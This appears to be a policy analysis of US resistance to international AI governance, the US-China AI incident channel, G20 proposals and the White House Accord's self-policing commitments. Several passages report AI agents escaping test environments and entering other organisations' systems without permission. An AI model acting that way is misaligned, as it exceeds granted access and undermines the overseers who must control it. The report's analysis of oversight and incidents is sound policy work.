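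He gave no evidence about incumbents, but there is a sound economic argument for the claim. A safety test that costs ten million dollars is a small expense for Google but could bankrupt a start-up. The administration also distrusts companies that ask for rules. When the heads of leading laboratories appealed for a slowdown and oversight in September 2026, Vice President JD Vance called their pleas a "Trojan horse", as Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) reports.

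The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* concedes that the suspicion deserves attention but argues that the case for regulation does not depend on what executives want. If a technology can do harm on a large scale, internal company policies are a poor safeguard, whether or not a rival company says so. The design of the rules also matters. Støre and Stubb asked for controls on frontier models, which start-ups with little money do not build. Kratsios told his New Delhi audience that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The cost of an outside safety test is a minor obstacle to a new competitor compared with that sum.

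A defender of the premise could say that as computing gets cheaper, a threshold meant to cover a few very large firms may come to cover hundreds of smaller ones. That is a real risk, and governments can reduce it by raising the threshold on a fixed schedule. The risk is a reason to write rules carefully, and it applies to national rules as much as to international ones.

Kratsios said poorer countries were falling behind in adopting AI because they lacked finance and technical skills. He announced new programmes at US lending agencies and a World Bank fund to help with finance, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers within the Peace Corps to help with skills. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented the rejection of global governance as part of pursuing "real AI sovereignty". Kratsios meant by this that a country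 should own and use the best available technology, most of it American, on infrastructure it controls.

Many of the governments he had in mind want both access and rules. At the Security Council in 2025, Sierra Leone's foreign minister called for a global framework because a few countries and companies held so much power over everyone else. Panama's foreign minister asked for an international regulatory framework "urgently". Pakistan's defence minister wanted UN help with skills and computing, and said that AI must not become "a tool of coercion or technological monopoly". These speakers do not represent every developing country, but their statements show that governments that fear exclusion can turn to the UN as well as to American suppliers.

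Relying on those suppliers also carries a risk of exclusion. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the Trump administration at one point used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models, and the company had to disable both. A country that had built public services on either model would have lost access to that model because of a decision in Washington. Kratsios promised partners that American companies would build the infrastructure and "it's yours", but owning a data centre does not include owning the model that runs in it.

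The charge about tyranny mixes two meanings of "control". On the day of Kratsios's New Delhi speech, Mint reports, Guterres said the UN panel should "make human control a technical reality". He meant that people should be able to direct and stop AI systems. Kratsios was talking about governments using AI, or rules on AI, to control people. Safety research on controlling AI systems does not by itself give any government more control over people.

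The charge still has some merit, because an authority that could decide who may train the most powerful models would hold enormous power, and authoritarian governments would want a share in running it. But power may also become concentrated without such an authority. Yoshua Bengio, later co-chair of the UN panel, told the same 2025 Council meeting that advanced AI could give a few companies, countries or individuals a disproportionate economic, political or military advantage. He warned states not to cede their sovereignty to companies. Anyone who fears tyranny therefore has to weigh both dangers, but Kratsios discussed only the one from regulators.

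The description of AI risks as "speculative" has also become less accurate since February 2026. AI agents have broken into outside websites without instructions to do so, and in November Trump himself told APEC leaders that AI had "some bad elements". The break-ins show that some oversight failures predicted by safety researchers can happen outside a laboratory, though they do not show that AI will destroy humanity.

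### The race with China

Trump's main reason is competition. "Whoever wins, superintelligence wins," he told the General Assembly, adding that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, Trump told reporters why the two had not talked at length about deeper cooperation on AI: "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." The Irish Times took this to mean that he had no interest in going beyond the AI incident hotline they had just agreed to.

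Good evidence supports the claim that the United States leads in AI. Kratsios cited benchmarks on which American services were more capable and better value than their competitors for nearly every use, and the United States had about five times China's share of supercomputing power, according to the UN panel's figures. The claim that restraint would lose this lead is weaker. If the lead is as large as Trump says, American companies could spend some extra weeks on testing and stay ahead. A short delay could matter if the lead is small, but that would contradict Trump's claim that the country is ahead "by a lot".

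The argument also depends on whether the United States would slow down alone or together with China. If it slowed down alone, China would gain, and few critics dispute this. An agreement under which both slowed down by the same amount would not change which country is ahead. Wolf (2026) argued in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* that a technological disarmament pact between the two would make everyone feel more secure.

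Whether Americans should prefer such a pact to a race depends on how likely the race is to end in disaster. Suppose an official scores an American victory at 100 points, a Chinese victory at 40, a joint slowdown at 70 and a global disaster at 0, and thinks the United States has an 80% chance of winning. Without a disaster, racing is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88 points, against 70 for the pact. If the pact carries no risk of disaster, racing is the better choice until its own risk passes about 20%. If the official scores a disaster at minus 400, because it would be far worse than a Chinese victory, that threshold falls to just under 4%.

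The numbers are invented, but they show where the two sides disagree. Officials who treat existential risk as ideology put the chance of disaster close to zero, and on that estimate racing is the better choice under almost any scoring. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Fortune that a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe by the end of the decade was unacceptable, according to The Indian Express. Someone who took that figure seriously could share Trump's dislike of a Chinese victory and still want a pact.

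The race could also be dangerous before anyone wins it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his co-authors Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals into sabotage, including attacks on data centres. Common Dreams cites their work against Trump's policy. The argument should concern any government leading the race, because its data centres would be the targets.

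The risk of cheating is the administration's best answer to its critics. If only the United States kept a pact, it would be under the one-sided restraint that Trump fears, and training a model is easier to hide than building a missile silo. Bengio, who favours international agreements, told the Security Council that countries may not trust each other, so any agreement on AI must be verifiable. He said that researchers were still working on the necessary software and hardware. Until they succeed, the United States has a reasonable case for refusing to limit its own development in exchange for a Chinese promise.

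That argument does not apply to every agreement. Governments can share accident reports or test methods without slowing down, and a partner that breaks its promise gains little. Trump accepted this when he agreed to the incident hotline with China. The race with China is a reason to refuse limits that are one-sided or impossible to check, but it gives little reason to reject a science panel.

### Safety measures at home

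Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2026 that the United States had worked with frontier laboratories on testing new capabilities, set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for cybersecurity flaws, and clarified which existing laws police and prosecutors could use. He concluded that there was "not a reason to pause" development or constrain it with new global structures, according to Anews.

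The list describes activity but does not show what the testers found or whether any company held back a model because of those findings. The measures had also not prevented that summer's incidents, in which agents from the leading American laboratories entered systems without permission. The Indian Express adds that developers still cannot reliably explain why their models do what they do, which limits how much assurance any test can provide.

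Persuasion goes further, arguing that tests before release and export controls fall far short of the threat and that only an international ban on developing superintelligence would be enough. Such a ban would be hard to verify, and the essay's case for it depends on the belief that no technical method of controlling such systems is in sight. Readers who doubt that belief can still accept the narrower criticism that the existing measures have gaps.

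In the administration's defence, no existing international body would have prevented the break-ins either. A national agency can reach an agreement with one company and test its model within weeks, while a treaty takes years to negotiate. Most of the important AI companies and computers are in the United States, so American officials are well placed to act first.

But domestic measures protect Americans only from developers that American law can reach. The closer Chinese companies come to matching American ones, the more Americans are exposed to models that no American agency has tested. Trump's warnings about Chinese competition weaken the claim that domestic measures are enough. If China could overtake the United States, the US government would have a strong interest in knowing how Chinese laboratories test their models, and it could find out only through espionage or some form of agreement.

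### Other governments

European governments have mostly argued for more cooperation. At the Security Council in 2025, Denmark supported "a cohesive global framework", and Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called the next day for a shared vision of AI "at a global level". Britain's deputy prime minister, Lammy, sounded more anxious, telling the Council in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* that superintelligence was "on the horizon". A year later the EU and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, backed the Norwegian and Finnish initiative.

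The Irish Times describes that initiative's safety tests as mandatory, while The Indian Express writes that the statement "asks" developers to test their systems and give independent evaluators access. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further, suggesting that the UN consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, modeled on its approach to climate change.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, objected most directly. Speaking at the APEC meeting in Shenzhen the day before Trump did, he called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and said it was "past time" to develop international frameworks, according to Daily Sabah. Canada is a close American ally and home to several leading AI researchers, so his view probably doesn't come from hostility to the United States or to the technology.

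China presents itself as the opposite of the United States on AI governance. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Council in 2025 that the UN should play a central role, and in September 2026 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". Both also attacked American technology restrictions in those speeches. CSIS concludes that Beijing sees UN governance as a way to reduce the American lead and win influence, which supports the administration's suspicion of China's motives.

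However, China did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish initiative. It supports rules made by consensus, which lets any government block a rule it dislikes. This makes China less committed to binding oversight than its speeches suggest, and it would also let the United States veto any rule aimed at it. Gold nevertheless found that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of Xi, who has called for laws, monitoring and early warning systems to keep AI under human control.

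Other countries do not fit neatly into either camp. India did not sign the initiative either. Russia told the Security Council in 2025 that AI as a general topic did not clearly fall within the Council's mandate, and complained that Western states were overrepresented there. Russia was also making a sovereignty argument, but against the West. Algeria's foreign minister wanted the UN to help protect sovereignty, and said Africa must not become a "lab rat" for testing AI technologies. CSIS found the same concern among many developing countries, whose governments argued that, as sovereign states, they should have a say in the new institutions. UN members generally agree that sovereignty should be respected, but the United States differs in thinking that a state protects its sovereignty by staying out of global AI governance.

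American analysts are also divided. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised the 2025 speech as a "respectful but firm" notice that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, but the UN has no power to do so, and its envoy disclaimed any. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted a clear change from the earlier US tone. CSIS offered the criticism most useful to Washington, warning that American absence leaves a leadership vacuum that China appears ready to fill. It also doubted that the UN, with so many conflicting views to reconcile, was the best place for substantial action. The administration could therefore be right about the UN's limits but still wrong to reduce its own influence there.

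### The split inside the administration

The officials who made this case abroad had not agreed on oversight at home. Curi reported on 2 September 2026 that the Commerce Department and Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy were competing for control of AI policy. Commerce holds many of the practical powers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation works with companies on testing their models. One source familiar with the administration's thinking dismissed Kratsios's staff as "thinkers" without such authority.

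The rivalry showed in the programme. Kratsios ran the first day and spoke by video with Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ran the second day. His guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman, and he stressed that he had invited people "only in person". One source blamed poor coordination for Musk not attending in person, while another said Musk had always planned to appear by video. The White House called the account of a rift "fake news", and Kratsios said "We're one team." Curi relied largely on anonymous sources, so the personal friction is less certain than the unresolved policy questions.

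The White House had finished a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release but had not published it. Officials were still debating a regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump on AI, opposed any new regulator and told the G20 ministers that "a thicket of laws" already applied. Officials had also not settled on a replacement for the Biden administration's rule on exporting advanced chips and models, which Kratsios had boasted in New Delhi of repealing.

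Curi does not describe any official on either side as favouring global governance, so the dispute gave other countries little hope that the American position would change. It has more bearing on the claim that domestic measures already keep development safe. Three weeks after Chapel Hill, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would pursue "permissionless innovation", which usually means that companies may release a product without asking the government first. The unpublished framework, however, provided for government reviews before release. Foreign ministers who heard that American safeguards made global rules unnecessary could not yet read the framework, one of the most important of those safeguards, and the administration had not decided who would enforce the rest.

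## The international cooperation Washington accepts

The Trump administration makes international agreements about AI fairly often. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance. In the seven months that followed, the administration launched a declaration on AI that more than 20 countries now support, offered the G20 a set of principles, and agreed with China to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Under their published terms, all are voluntary and none creates a standing body open to every state. Most are about trade. The understandings with China deal most directly with the dangers of AI, but the two governments have published very little about them.

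### Cooperation through trade

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under it, groups of American companies assemble complete packages, which officials call the American AI "stack", to sell abroad. Each package covers chips, data centres, models and applications, and must include cybersecurity measures. The government supports the sales with loans and diplomacy. A foreign health ministry could, for instance, buy the computers, a model and a program for reading X-rays from one group of companies and run all of it in its own capital.

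The White House expanded the offer in New Delhi. The Commerce Department would include a partner country's leading AI companies in the packages, and partners could keep sensitive data within their borders. Partners must pay for the systems and repay any loans, but the announcement doesn't require them to run safety tests or report accidents. The order's cybersecurity requirement applies to the American sellers and covers protecting models from hackers, not testing whether the models behave dangerously.

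Buyers of advanced American chips face one strict condition, which is meant to limit China's access to the chips and does not cover how safely they are used. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using such chips through data centres in other countries. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

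The AI Agent Standards Initiative comes closer to safety work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, announced in New Delhi that it would help develop standards to make AI agents secure and able to work with one another. The break-ins by American companies' agents later that year showed why such standards might be needed. But companies can ignore the institute's standards unless a law or contract requires them. The standards would reach other countries mainly through the market, as governments bought agents built to them. Buying the agents would not give those governments a vote on the standards, whereas members of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, help write the rules they are expected to follow.

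The State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains from minerals to chips, in December 2025. At its second summit, in Washington on 25 June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity. He said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than primarily as something to restrict, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He also criticised countries that try to build every part of the technology themselves. Under what he called "innovation sovereignty", each country would specialise and rely on trusted partners for the rest.

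Partners can expect a more secure place in the supply chain and closer ties with American firms. Countries that support the declaration are mainly endorsing an attitude to regulation that Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau described as pro-innovation. In the same speech, he dismissed "the myth of AI global governance" developing at the UN and in China's WAICO. Neither man mentioned a safety duty in the remarks that IANS reported.

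Joining Pax Silica has not stopped Singapore from seeking safety rules elsewhere. Singapore was a founding member and buys American technology, but three months after the Washington summit it backed the Norwegian and Finnish call for international controls.

### The request to the G20

The United States also favoured light regulation at the G20. At the September technology meeting in Chapel Hill, it asked members not to create new organisations to oversee AI, and Kratsios offered them a text called the "Carolina Principles". Countries that adopt the text agree to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", invest in basic research and improve the commercial prospects of new technology, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), a Reuters report.

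Under the clause on regulation, a government should first check whether existing law covers a problem. Discrimination law may be enough if a bank's AI system turns down women for loans they could afford. But if an AI agent copies itself onto computers in three countries, existing law may be inadequate, and a government could reasonably call the problem novel. The principle therefore allows more regulation than the phrase "hands-off" suggests. The request not to create new organisations limits this somewhat, since existing agencies would have to enforce any new rule.

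Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, called the American position effective because it was procedural, in that Washington was asking members not to build bodies that could write rules, instead of proposing rules it preferred. That description leaves out the Carolina Principles, which propose how governments should regulate. But Stan is right that agreed wording matters even though the G20 cannot compel anyone, because governments cite it when they act at home.

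The request also left existing bodies alone. Stan noted that in the same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The United States is a member of the board, which G20 governments set up in 2009 to monitor risks to the financial system. Washington can accept a warning about AI from an international body, at least when finance ministries and central banks run it.

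In 2019 G20 leaders, including Trump, welcomed non-binding principles that call for AI systems to be robust, secure and safe. In early December 2026 it was still unclear whether any G20 member had adopted the Carolina Principles. Canada had sent its delegation to Chapel Hill to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety".

The G-20's foreign ministers met in Atlanta at the end of October and issued no joint communiqué. Secretary of State Marco Rubio instead released a chairman's statement, which mentioned no agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *G-20 foreign ministers end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues*. Diplomats blamed the wars in Ukraine and Iran, American tariffs and China's conduct in the South China Sea; AI was not the main obstacle.

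On the sidelines, the United States, Australia, India and Japan did agree on a statement that praised AI as a source of economic growth. But the other three countries, though close partners willing to cooperate, would not adopt Trump's term "Super Intelligence". The statement used it six times, each with an asterisk, with a footnote saying that in those countries the term "refers to 'artificial intelligence'".

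G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The group works by consensus, so Canada and the European members would have to agree to any joint text that opposed new AI regulators.

### The incident channel and dialogue with China

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. According to the Chinese government's summary, they discussed risks and governance, and China argued that the UN should be the main channel for global rules. The talks then stalled. Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue in Beijing two years later (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they added a channel for reporting incidents. CNA reports that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" that month, so the idea came at least partly from Washington.

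*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the US and Chinese governments' statements on the September result, which are worded almost identically. The two governments established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government expected it "in November 2026".

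The White House also wrote that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text used "AI" instead. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Xi then told his hosts that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump's descriptions of Xi's views are therefore weak evidence unless a Chinese source confirms them.

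A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese officials would see an attack from the United States and might assume the American government had ordered it. A quick message explaining the accident, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might stop China from retaliating.

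To do that, the two governments would have to agree on which incidents justify using the channel and what information each side would share. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that they had specified neither and had set no start date. The nuclear accident convention of 1986, which both countries have joined, is far more exact, requiring a state to give notice at once and say what happened, when and where.

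American officials would also have to report accidents at American companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had focused on the channel in the talks before the summit, did not sound ready for that in November. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from" Chinese models (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). That is wrong, because OpenAI had already disclosed that its own agents broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

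To make such an arrangement last, Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommended regular meetings with a narrow scope, drawing on the maritime and air safety talks that the two militaries have held under a 1998 agreement. They argued that such talks can survive when both sides see practical value in them. However, China suspended the military talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until April 2024. An AI dialogue suspended in the same way would be unavailable during a political crisis, when the two countries would need it most.

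In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiations or an attempt at an arms-control deal. The exchange would cover only shared problems, such as cyber threats, misuse for weapons and unreliable systems, and would exclude export controls. Citing the stalled Geneva talks, they also ask both governments to send technical experts alongside senior officials. Their plan gives each side little reason to refuse, but it would not restrain either country's development of AI.

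Keeping chips out of the discussion may be harder than hoped. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Beijing saw infighting in the administration and did not know whom to talk to. In early December, it was still unclear whether officials had held a separate round of talks in November. The Korea Times had taken the White House's phrase to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen.

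At the September summit, the US and Chinese militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but a military crisis that began with an AI system's error would require the same communication channels as any other.

### What Shenzhen added

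Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the account the Chinese government published that day, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In the Chinese account, both sides also pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not published an account by 20 November.

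The better-known results come from statements American officials made afterwards. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", Frudd reported.

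VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the military point in any written statement released after the talks. The lack of a written version matters because Bessent described the point in two different ways. He first referred to "any military decisions", which would cover a ship's defence system that fires at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. Later in the interview he said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would not cover that system. He did not define "major" or explain whether being "involved" means approving an action or only watching a screen.

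Without a written text, each government can choose the version it prefers. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions must stay with people. He also said China's military was using AI to decide faster than its opponents. The United States is building its own autonomous forces, and in September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command.

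Biden and Xi reached an earlier, firmer understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was not binding and covered only one kind of weapon, but the White House published the wording, so anyone can look up what the two leaders agreed.

| Point | In a published US text? | In a published Chinese text? | Other basis |
|---|---|---|---|
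| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Yes, September | Yes, September | None needed |
| Channel for AI incidents | Yes, September | Yes, September | None needed |
| Shared use of "super intelligence" | Yes, September | No | Trump's social media post |
| More coordination on AI safety risks | No US account by 20 November | Yes, November | None needed |
| Humans involved in major military actions | No | No | Bessent's CNBC interview |
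| "Joint guardrails" | None reported | None reported | Trump's remarks to reporters |
| "Moderate regulations for safety purposes" | None reported | None reported | Trump's Fox News interview |

### Trump's two positions on regulation

The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of American policy. In his APEC speech before the summit, Trump opposed "globalist regulation" and "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. After the summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", and that they would work together on them. He qualified this with "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. CNA, citing Reuters, also reports that he spoke of moderate regulation.

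Perhaps Trump objects to the UN as a forum, and will accept from one powerful state what he refuses there. The events of September support this. On 22 September, Trump denounced globalist schemes, and the same day Guterres asked the leading countries to share safety information. Three days later, the White House announced a channel for sharing information about AI incidents with China. On incidents, Guterres's request and the channel with China differed mainly in who would receive the information.

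The choice of forum cannot be the whole explanation, though. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration alongside more than 80 other countries and organisations. It also asked G20 members not to set up AI regulators, even though a domestic regulator in Canada, for example, would involve no international forum.

Another possibility is that Trump objects to binding agreements. That would fit everything his administration has accepted since 2025, from the New Delhi declaration to the incident channel, because the United States could abandon any of it without breaking a treaty. But the United States also voted against appointing the members of the UN Scientific Panel, and Vance refused the 2025 Paris statement, though neither the panel nor the statement could bind anyone. Trump's use of "regulations" is also hard to reconcile with this explanation, since the word normally means rules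 that people must obey.

The two objections together explain American conduct much better than either alone. The administration refuses binding international rules on AI, whoever proposes them. It is also wary of voluntary cooperation organised by a standing UN body, apparently because it expects such bodies to grow. It accepts voluntary arrangements that it leads, that involve a few chosen partners, or that require nothing further after signing. Paris remains an exception, perhaps because of the statement's content and Vance's hostility to safety talk at the time.

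This account explains the incident channel but not the Fox interview. In September Trump wanted to leave AI alone and turned down deeper cooperation with China, but two months later he promised to work with China on regulation. He may have changed his mind, since he had become more cautious about AI by then, or he may have been speaking loosely after a friendly summit. He didn't describe a rule, name an agency to write one or set a date, and the Commerce Department's new chip controls against China took effect the day he met Xi.

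The most charitable interpretation is that each government would regulate its own companies along similar lines. That would respect the principle that Americans' own representatives make the rules for Americans, and it would need no international authority. It would still conflict with the policy Trump's officials took to the G20, because Washington would be planning new AI rules with Beijing while urging its allies to avoid them. The speech and the interview can be reconciled only by assuming a plan that no official has described. Until one does, the interview is better evidence of Trump's mood than of American policy. He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December and could put the guardrails in writing then.

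## What the companies promised in the White House Accord

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies promised to monitor their own frontier models, hire outsiders to check the monitoring, and have their boards of directors oversee the results. Trump calls this "self-policing", a word people use for several arrangements, some of which protect the public far better than others.

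### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest form of self-regulation is a company's own policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions OpenAI will take before releasing such a model. OpenAI wrote the framework, tests its own models against it and can change it at any time.

Under an industry code, companies agree on common rules, often through a trade association. American film ratings work this way. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, runs the ratings system, and most cinemas won't admit children to an R-rated film without an adult. No law requires studios to seek a rating, but they will struggle to get an unrated film into cinemas.

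A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that polices an industry under the supervision of a government agency. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American stockbrokers. By law, nearly every firm that trades securities with the public must join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules of conduct, inspects firms' records and punishes offenders. If a broker pushes retired clients into risky shares to earn commissions, FINRA can demand the broker's emails, hold a hearing, impose a fine and ban the broker from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, can change them, and hears appeals from people FINRA has punished.

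In co-regulation, companies write or run the detailed rules, while a public authority approves them and can punish breaches. Under Australia's Online Safety Act of 2021, industry associations draft codes on handling material such as child abuse images. The eSafety Commissioner, a public official, registers a code only if it adequately protects the public, and can seek penalties against a company that ignores an order to comply. Co-regulation overlaps with self-regulatory organisations such as FINRA, whose rules also need official approval. The main difference is that FINRA punishes most offenders itself, whereas in Australia the commissioner acts against them.

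| Arrangement | Who writes the rules? | Who checks? | Who can punish a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | The company | Only the company |
| Industry code | Companies together | The companies or their association | The association, usually by expulsion at most |
| Self-regulatory organisation | A private body, with government approval | The private body | The private body and the agency above it |
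| Co-regulation | Companies, with government approval | Companies and a public authority | The public authority |
| The Accord | Each company, with some shared standards to come | Each company and an auditor it hires | Nobody named |

The Accord most resembles six company policies with a common outline. Each company designs its own controls and decides who will check them. The companies also promised to set standards together, and the Accord would become an industry code once they agreed on some. The signatories gave no public body the power to approve their rules or punish a breach, so the Accord is weaker than arrangements that do. Trump also signed it, but it assigns the government no tasks.

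### The document and its signatories

The Accord is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it on Truth Social, his social media platform, as one page of text and one page of signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces nearly all of the text.

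Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House later listed xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Most reports name Brockman, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as the signatory.

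Several important companies attended the meeting but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of the chip designer AMD and the data company Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon are the most significant of these because both made safety commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, and both build their own models and rent out other companies' models through their data centres.

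The effect of Nvidia's signature is less clear. The commitments apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, while Nvidia mainly sells the chips those companies use. Nvidia also builds its own models, but the signatories did not define "frontier", so Nvidia can largely decide which of its models the Accord covers.

The Accord's opening lines cover more companies than signed it. They make "every company" responsible for developing its technology safely, and refer to companies "training and deploying" frontier models. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that few companies train such models but many deploy them. For example, a hospital group that builds an assistant for its patients on Google's model is deploying a frontier model. The hospital group has promised nothing under the Accord, and Google has not promised to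 make its customers follow the same rules.

### The four layers

The signatories agreed to "four layers of controls and audits", the same structure that large companies use for their accounts. Those companies have procedures to prevent errors and theft, an internal audit team that tests the procedures, an outside accounting firm, and a committee of directors that the auditors report to. American law requires most of this of listed companies and puts the outside accountants under public supervision, which the Accord lacks.

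The first layer consists of internal controls. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and their *alignment*, meaning how far a model does what its developers intend, during training and deployment. The monitoring covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company's own engineers do this work at its expense and report to the board committee described below.

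This layer mostly requires companies to monitor their models. The signatories did not list the capabilities that would be too dangerous to release or explain what makes a control "robust". If a company discovered that its new model could help an amateur make nerve gas, it would have done the monitoring it promised. The Accord requires companies to fix "issues", so the company would have to do more only if it counted the discovery as one. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, by contrast, companies promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

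The companies must also "ensure" that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is firmer than the rest of the layer because it promises a result. This commitment responds to incidents that summer. Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, as well as testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI. If such a break-in happened again, the company responsible would clearly have broken this promise, whereas it is hard to establish that a company has broken the others in the layer.

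For the second layer, each company must "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The company chooses and pays the team, whose reports go to the board committee. The signatories did not specify whether the team can halt a training run or only advise the people in charge of it. They also did not commit to keeping the team separate from the staff who build the models, or to protecting its members from dismissal if they delay a profitable product. Crowell & Moring note that many developers already have internal safety teams, so this layer may change little at some companies.

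In the third layer, "an independent external auditor or evaluator" chosen by the company assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The Accord does not mention payment, but the White House has since spoken of companies hiring an auditor, so presumably the company pays as well. That creates a familiar conflict of interest, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The Accord does not define "independent" either, so an auditor could perhaps sell the company other services or own its shares.

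Auditors and evaluators also do different jobs. An auditor typically checks whether a company follows its own procedures, for instance by reading its logs to see if staff investigated every alarm. An evaluator tests the model directly, perhaps by trying to get it to escape from a closed computer network. Because the Accord joins the two with "or", a company can choose whichever it finds more comfortable. It can also decide how often the assessments happen, how much the outsider may see and what qualifications the outsider needs. California passed laws in October to create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring, but the Accord has no such process.

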